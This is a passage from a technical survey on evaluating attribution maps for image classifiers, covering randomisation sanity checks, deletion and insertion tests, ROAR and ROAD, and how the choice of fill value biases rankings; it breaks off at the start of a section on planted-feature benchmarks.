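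That conclusion is too strong, given the human tests. People could not have used the pictures to predict GoogLeNet's responses with 82% accuracy if the pictures had no connection with how it processes photographs. We should also expect some difference in paths, because a synthetic picture may show a pattern without its usual surroundings in photographs. VITAL would probably do better on this check because it is designed to match the activations of real images, but partly by copying those surroundings.

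Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the pictures are guaranteed to be reliable only if the experimenter already knows a great deal about the network. For example, a linear unit's best picture determines how the unit responds to every other image, but only someone who knows that the unit is linear can draw that conclusion. The researchers suggest building networks with a structure that makes such conclusions safe, instead of only improving the pictures.

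## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Geirhos and colleagues had to alter a network deliberately to make its pictures stop matching what its units do. An attribution map can fail to reflect even an unaltered network, because a method may draw most of the map from the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues checked for this in 2018 with two randomisation tests, and found that some popular methods gave almost the same map for a trained network and a randomised one. Later work confirmed the problem for several methods but also found that the tests can mislead, especially on images with a single object.

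### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers in stages, starting with the layer that outputs the logits and working down towards the pixels. After each stage, they made a new map and compared it with the original. Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, took 17 stages. They also tested small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some with two convolutional layers and some with only fully connected layers. In a variation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

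For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained the small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks do no better than chance. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on those scans produces the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

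They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels from lowest to highest attribution. They computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. For ImageNet, they added two measures that suit natural images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps window by window, and the other measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. Pairs of random maps scored close to zero on all of these measures.

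| Method | After randomising weights from the top | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes a lot, as does SmoothGrad's |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object stays; signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Outline stays; signs change |
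| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes | Guided backpropagation changes visibly but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. They also found that, for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the network was trained or had completely random weights.

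Grad-CAM's pass depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. Without the bug, those maps do change once the early layers are reached, but randomising the last layer still has no effect on them.

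### An outline that comes from the image

Integrated gradients gives a mixed result because, with a black reference, it multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, as gradient times input does. If the weights are random, the gradient is essentially random, so the map is the image multiplied by random numbers. On MNIST, the black background always gets zero, so the digit appears in the map whatever the weights are. The signs come from the gradient, so they become random, and the signed rank correlation falls to about zero.

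A similarity measure that ignores signs can make this look like near-perfect agreement. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short paper that came before the full study, had used only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and that two maps which share many zeros have a high rank correlation even if they have nothing else in common. If the maps share a fraction z of zeros and are otherwise unrelated, the unsigned correlation works out at about

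3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are.

Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels that weren't black. The unsigned correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It can't drop much further, because brighter pixels still tend to get larger attributions. Even multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives maps with a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs and counted all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

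They also noticed that the sum of the attributions shrinks towards zero as the randomisation proceeds. By completeness, this sum equals the difference between the scores of the digit and the black image, and a randomised network gives both nearly the same score. The change is not visible in the heat maps if the program stretches each one to the full range of colours.

So the numbers in an integrated gradients map depend on the weights, but the picture a person sees depends on them much less, particularly if it shows only absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues reported both versions of the correlation in their full study and also drew this distinction.

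The effect is strongest on black backgrounds, but it also occurs on photographs. In Inception v3's map for a photograph of a junco, the shape of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication and kept only the average gradient. On an Inception network, the maps then looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM was about half that of the ordinary version. They recommend making both maps and comparing them to see how much of the pattern comes from the image. With a network that classifies text, the ordinary version changed too, partly because they summed the attributions for each word, and positive and negative values cancelled.

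### How an untrained network draws edges

Guided backpropagation has no such multiplication, so something else must explain its outlines. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The two looked strikingly similar, which makes the edge detector's output a useful control map.

A single untrained layer can produce a gradient map that highlights edges. Suppose a network slides one filter over the image, applies a rectifier and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that fall on that pixel, counting only the filter positions where the rectifier is active. Suppose also that the image is a row of pixels, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 1, −3, 1. The filter's output is −1 within the dark stretch and −5 within the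 bright stretch, so the rectifier is off in both. The output is positive only when the filter is centred on the last dark pixel, where it is 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The gradient is 1, −3 and 1 at that pixel and its two neighbours, in order from left to right, and 0 everywhere else.

The numbers vary with the filters, but the same rectifiers are active throughout a uniform area, and the set of active rectifiers usually changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

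Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, do have a proof for guided backpropagation, in a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a rectifier and a layer of random weights that produces the logits. Let y be a small patch of the image, w a filter, and V the weight that connects the filter's output at that patch to the chosen logit. For each patch, the method computes

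Σ max(V, 0) × w, where the sum includes only the filters with w·y > 0.

The argument has four steps:

1. Random filters point in all directions equally often. The condition w·y > 0 comes from the forward rectifier and keeps the half that point roughly towards the patch.
2. When the program averages these filters, the parts at right angles to y cancel. What remains is a multiple of y, which is a copy of the patch.
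3. Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals, so only positive values of V count. The copies therefore add up.
4. Returning every patch to its place in the picture gives approximately the original image.

The class affects the map only through V, and any set of random values gives the same result. The plain gradient also keeps the negative values of V, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution ignores the condition in the first step and also gives noise in this network. With max-pooling, however, deconvolution returns signals mainly to positions where the filter's response was positive, and the image reappears.

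The average becomes accurate with a moderate number of filters because each filter is small. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network has to recover the whole image at once, and in their experiments one with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

Nie and colleagues' argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and image patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. Guided backpropagation then reconstructs only part of the image, which is why the maps look clean. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Across 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. An adversarial change that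 made the network label a panda "busby" altered the gradient map but not the guided one. A network with trained convolutional layers and random later layers also gave nearly the same guided maps as a fully trained one. Guided maps therefore contain some information about which patterns the convolutional layers respond to, but hardly any about how the network uses those patterns to choose a class.

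### Relevance that no longer depends on the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in many versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Among the methods with modified backward rules that they tested, only DeepLIFT did not have it. The basic LRP rule did not have it either, but in a ReLU network that rule amounts to gradient times input.

The versions that fail distribute relevance mainly by positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the shares after one, two and three layers are 60/40, 52/48 and 50.4/49.6. If it starts in the right unit, they are 40/60, 48/52 and 49.6/50.4. After three layers, the shares hardly depend on the starting point, which is what distinguishes one class from another. Sixt and colleagues prove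 that long chains of non-negative shares generally converge this way. DeepLIFT keeps negative contributions, which can preserve the difference.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's LRP map for "Persian cat" was practically the same as its map for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues think this went unnoticed partly because pictures in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show only one class of object. Few people would have had a reason to compare maps for two classes when the picture showed only one.

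### When both maps should look the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that simple images can also make a sound method appear to fail. On MNIST, each picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. An untrained network may also represent the digit reasonably well, since there is nothing else to represent, and a correct map for it could highlight the digit too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were faithful to both networks. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually alone and near the centre.

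They describe this as confounding. The task, meaning the images and their labels, determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. They propose to measure the effect of training across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x).

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test uses only the ordinary task for each dataset. "Confounding" may be too strong a word, because the task can affect the map for a given image only through the network. But the formula allows for many possible trained networks, and a method may distinguish some of them from a random network and not others.

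Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ, and tested the plain gradient and guided backpropagation:

- In the half-digit task, they deleted half of the digit in a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the guided backpropagation maps from this network clearly differed from those of a random one.
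- In the digit-plus-shape task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.
- In the paired-image task, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboon. The label was always the class from the first group. A network called ResNet18 learned this with about 77% accuracy. Its maps marked only the espresso, whereas those of a random network marked both photographs.

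Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed in all three. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original tests give no reason to prefer one to the other. They present their results as example maps, without similarity scores, so it is hard to judge how consistent the differences are.

The results are also compatible with those of Nie and Sixt and their colleagues. In the paired images, a baboon is never the right answer, so the network can learn to suppress baboons in its convolutional layers, and a map that reflects only those layers will still leave the baboon dark. Guided backpropagation had failed when it had to produce maps of two classes from the same network, which none of the three tasks required. Yona and Greenfeld's results refute the claim that its maps are independent of the weights, but they don't show that the maps depend on the class.

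### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise technical objections that apply to any dataset. One concerns SSIM, which for a window in maps A and B is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ stands for the means, σ² for the variances, σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. The test counts this as success. But a method that returned new random numbers every time would succeed just as well, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise. A low SSIM therefore can't separate a map that responds to the weights from one that is merely noisy.

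Another objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after. Strongly active units also tend to stay important. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a randomly weighted sum is at most about 3%, by a formula that Binder and colleagues prove. In a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, randomising a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then hardly change, which would count against it in the test.

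They also covered the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the order in the weight test. On pictures with one main object, a map that highlights the object's textured parts should do well on a deletion test even if it doesn't depend on the class, so this result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful.

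Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the weight test only to check whether randomisation changes the maps at all, not to rank methods that pass. Several of them helped invent LRP, which scores badly on the test, but their mathematical points hold for any method. But their objections don't explain the cat and dog maps, because Sixt and colleagues obtained both from one network whose weights had not been randomised.

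### Revised tests and later results

*Sanity Checks Revisited*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hedström and colleagues, proposes two fixes for the weight test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) returns to both. The "smooth" version uses repeated sampling to reduce the advantage a method gets from noise. The "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using a similarity measure. An edge detector gives the same map before and after, so its complexity doesn't rise. A method that always returns random numbers shouldn't gain anything either, since its maps are equally complex both times. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original test. But a rise in complexity after randomisation can't establish that the original map marked the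 right pixels.

Results on more complicated scenes suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and their SmoothGrad versions on three detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. They inspected maps for 15 COCO images and scored how the maps changed after complete randomisation. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD, an older detector. With Faster R-CNN, the integrated gradients methods scored 5 and the guided backpropagation methods only 1.

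Guided backpropagation got the top score because EfficientDet-D0 contains no rectifiers, so the method's special rule never applies and it reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps developed a checkerboard pattern, which kept the SSIM high even though the pattern's centre moved. The sample is small and the scoring partly subjective, but a pass on one network design clearly doesn't guarantee a pass on another.

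Researchers still disagree about what guided backpropagation and similar methods show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the inputs. That would explain why the maps have clear outlines and depend only weakly on class, but it would mean that they aren't attributions in the usual sense. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still used guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails a sanity check.

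### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a method gives the same map for a trained and a random network, its maps of that image can't be used to find out what training changed. Whether the method is at fault depends on why the maps match. The maps may correctly match because the image contains only one object or because skip connections have preserved the network's answer. They may also match only on a measure that ignores signs and counts shared black pixels. Matching maps are the strongest evidence against a method when the image contains several objects and the randomisation has changed the network's scores.

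Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that some part of the network affects the map, which is also true of random numbers computed from the weights. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests as checks to run before using a method, and Yona and Greenfeld warn that even a careful version may be too weak to distinguish one method from another.

The case against guided backpropagation and the positive versions of LRP goes beyond the weight test. A proof or a known mechanism explains each method's result on that test, and their maps also barely change with the class. The class check is easy to run on a trained network, using a photograph of two objects it can recognise, such as a cat and a dog, and a map for each class. If the two maps are the same, they can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

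## Does removing the highlighted pixels test a map fairly?

If a method gives different maps for "cat" and "dog", its maps depend on the class, but the pixels they mark may still have had little effect on the network's output. A more direct test is to remove those pixels and see whether the class score falls. However, the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the result can depend more on the replacement than on the map.

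### Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n

In a deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces them with a fill value, such as black, a few at a time. It runs the network again after each of L steps. If xₖ is the image after k steps and f is the class probability (some researchers use the logit), the deletion score is the average

Deletion = [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_L)] / (L + 1).

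A low score is good because it means the class probability fell early. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. In this test, a high average is good.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use a closely related measure, the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], where the sum runs from k = 1 to L.

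This equals the original probability minus the deletion score, so a high value is good. The program can also remove the least relevant pixels first, and a good map then keeps the probability high for as long as possible. If the fill is the same, this produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order.

These tests use only the order of the pixels, not the sizes of their attributions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a property called Sensitivity-n that does involve the sizes. A map has it if, for every set T of n pixels,

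Σ Aᵢ over the pixels in T = S(x) − S(x with T removed),

where Aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. When n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness, with the fill as the reference image.

For some networks, no map can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. In the AND network described earlier, hiding either pixel lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires each pixel's attribution to be 1. Hiding both pixels also lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to 1. Researchers therefore measure how close a map comes to satisfying Sensitivity-n. They remove many random sets of n pixels and calculate the correlation between the drop in score and the sum of the removed pixels' attributions.

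### How the fill can decide the winner

The table uses invented numbers to compare two maps, A and B, of the same photograph and network, each tested with two fills.

| Fill | Map | Probability at the start, after one step and after two | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Black | B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Blur | A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Blur | B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.67 |

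Map A scores better than map B when the highlighted pixels are replaced with black, but worse when they are blurred. This could happen if A highlights an area of plain colour, which blurring hardly changes, and B highlights fine texture, which blurring destroys.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found such reversals in practice. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using fills that included black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, and it was similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

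A linear network shows why this happens. If the score is Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − r). The best map for the deletion test ranks the pixels by this quantity. With black fill, r is 0 and the quantity becomes wᵢxᵢ, which is gradient times input. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the same optimal order in this case. A different fill can change the best order. For example, suppose two pixels have weights of 2 and 1 and values of 0.5 and 0.9. Black fill lowers the score by 1.0 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the first should rank higher. White fill, with r = 1, raises the score by 1.0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the order should be reversed.

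Picard and colleagues also claim that adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the removed pixels makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal for a linear network. Their proof appears to contain a sign error. The noise brightens a pixel by ½ on average, which raises the score by half the pixel's weight. Removing the pixels with the largest weights first therefore gives the highest deletion score, when the best order should give the lowest. Their broader conclusion still holds, because replacing removed pixels with white instead of black is enough to change the best order.

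Black fill also can't test most of an MNIST image, because most of the pixels are already black and filling them changes nothing. Suppose a network distinguishes a 3 from an 8 by the gap on the left, and a faithful map ranks that gap first. Filling the gap with black leaves the probability unchanged, so the map gets a poor deletion score. Gradient times input avoids this penalty because it gives every black pixel zero. White fill would test the gap by closing it, but it would leave the white parts of the digit unchanged.

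### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that a partly erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network can't handle such an image, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

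Picard and colleagues found that changing the fill affected the rankings from insertion tests much less than those from deletion tests, but this may not make insertion tests more reliable. To measure how unnatural the altered images were, they compared the network's internal activations for each one with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. The stable insertion rankings may therefore reflect how quickly each method produces images that resemble the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, did not give stable rankings.

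### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to let a network get used to the altered images. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network and use one attribution method to make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
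4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. A map is judged better if these networks are less accurate. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). As controls, they removed pixels at random or in the order given by an edge detector. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet.

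| Order of removal | Accuracy with 10% removed | With 50% removed | With 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from the gradient | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from the gradient | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

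The three basic methods mostly did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that they did worse at every level and on every dataset, but in their figures, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both make maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the attributions and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random removal on ImageNet.

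Part of the reason may be that the program removes pixels with large negative attributions last, although a pixel that counts strongly against a class may be informative. Squaring the attributions before ranking removes the sign, and this alone put the basic methods slightly ahead of random. Removing the sign doesn't explain the much larger gains from averaging squared attributions, which Hooker and colleagues leave as an open question.

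ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. Few groups have the computing power to do this on large photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 because testing eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, would have required too many training runs on ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. In its results, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed when the ranking came from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based relative of DeepLIFT.

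### Does retraining still test the original network?

A map is supposed to explain the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Suppose every picture of a boat has two identical tags, one in each upper corner, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left tag. When ROAR removes that tag, the new network learns to use the right tag instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly.

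Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. Testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy of the information was gone. This is a reasonable defence of ROAR as a test of which pixels contain information about the class, but it doesn't establish which of those pixels a particular network used, as the example of the tags shows.

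An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues built to support ROAR also illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label records whether z is positive. The vector a is non-zero for only four features, so only these contain the signal z. The noise η, multiplied by d, affects all 16, and ε is a small amount of separate noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that only ROAR had correctly identified the bad ranking.

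The formula suggests another explanation. In the four informative features, the shared noise is typically about ten times as strong as the signal, so the best linear model also gives weight to the other 12 features to cancel the noise. Removing those 12 features disrupts this cancellation, but a retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore reflected the original model's reliance on the 12 features and was not an artefact, even though ROAR correctly showed that the information about the label was in the other four.

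Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution map can also score better on ROAR without containing more information about the network. They blurred maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add any such information, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Taking the highest value in each small neighbourhood of the map improved the result in 74 of the 81.

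One could object that blurring makes the existing information easier to use, much as averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate. Song and colleagues also ran a simpler control that avoids this objection, in which they removed half of each bird photograph without looking at any map. The new network's accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to do without because their neighbours contain similar information, whereas a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head.

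Scattered random pixels are therefore a poor control for smooth maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed area may explain some of their advantage. A fairer control would remove random areas about as compact as those the map marks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its ROAR result.

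### Filling gaps from the surrounding pixels

Compact shapes can also make a good map look bad. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A faithful map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a grey patch. The new network can use the patch's position to answer correctly every time, so the map appears useless.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested whether this happens with real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which mark the pixels a method would remove and contain no colours. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network predicted the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete images.

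They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If x′ is the filled image, M the mask and C the class, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′),

where the vertical bar means "when the following quantity is already known". The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, namely how much the remaining pixels reveal about the class. The second is how much the mask reveals. If anyone can recognise the removed pixels by their colour, the filled image already gives away the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. A less obvious fill makes the third term larger and reduces the bias.

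Rong and colleagues therefore estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours. The four pixels beside, above and below it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the estimates by their regularity.

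They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well different versions of the test agreed on the ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
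| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues left retraining out of their method, ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It also tests the original network, which avoids the main objection to retraining. Experiments on the larger photographs in Food-101 supported these findings.

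But two versions of a test can agree and share the same bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The interpolation probably contributes. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are so similar that it restores an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly, but it can't reconstruct the middle of a large gap. A map that marks scattered pixels may therefore do badly even if the network relies on them.

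### A fill made for each network

Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove information without making the image too unnatural. None of the standard fills they tested did both well. The fills that lowered the logits most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Some fills did not count as empty, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the fill.

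A generator that fills the removed pixels with a realistic background can put back the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map marks the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the score hardly changes and the map appears to have failed.

Their own fill is an image that the network treats as nearly empty. They make it with MACO, one of the methods of hidden-unit visualisation described earlier. Instead of activating a unit, the search minimises

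‖h(x)‖²,

where h(x) contains the activations of the layer just before the logits. If these all reach zero, the logits depend only on constants that are the same for every image. The program runs the search once per network and uses the resulting picture to fill gaps in every photograph.

In experiments by Picard and colleagues, this fill balanced removing information and keeping the image natural better than the standard fills did. However, the search may not find the best solution, and each network needs its own picture. A patch of the picture may also affect the network differently when part of a photograph surrounds it. The experiments also don't show that tests using this fill rank attribution methods correctly.

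### How well the tests agree

If deletion tests measured a real property of attribution methods, one would expect them to give similar rankings on different images. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with statistics from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether several raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha then measures the agreement:

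α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10, filling the removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours. They conclude that these measures can be statistically unreliable for individual maps. So the method with the best average over a dataset may not be the best for a particular image. Some of this variation may arise because a method suits some images better than others, but someone relying on a single map still can't tell from the average whether that map is good.

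Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared the tests themselves. They applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They also included three control maps, made from random numbers, an edge detector and a blob at the image centre. Six of the measures test faithfulness by removing or adding pixels. No two of these six gave significantly correlated rankings for every combination of network and dataset.

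The fill also affected the rankings when Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random values. Only one of the six measures ranked the methods similarly with all four fills, and it removes square patches instead of single pixels. For the ordinary deletion test on single pixels, some pairs of fills gave rankings with a correlation below 0.2.

None of the six measures consistently ranked the control maps at the bottom. On ResNet-50, two versions of the deletion test gave the random map a good rank. Another measure, which checks whether the class probability rises steadily as pixels are added, ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset. A blob or an edge detector might sometimes mark pixels that the network uses, which could explain a good rank for either of them but not for a random map.

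Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating these tests with several fills. This would reveal a method that scores best with only one of them, like map A in the invented example, but not an error that all the fills share, such as a bias toward maps whose removed pixels leave the network with an image especially unlike the ones it was trained on.

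## Do the maps find evidence that was planted in the data?

Deletion tests remove parts of an image to find out which ones mattered, and the damage itself can determine the result. Another approach is to leave the images intact but build the dataset so that only one part of each image predicts the label. If a network classifies these images correctly, the experimenter knows roughly where a faithful map should be bright.

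Most experiments of this kind have four steps:

1. Build images whose labels depend only on a planted feature, such as a shape in a random position, and save a mask of its pixels.
2. Train a network on these images.
3. Check that the network relies on the feature. High accuracy on new images is one sign. A better check is to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.
4. Make attribution maps for new images and compare them with the masks.

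Two common measures are

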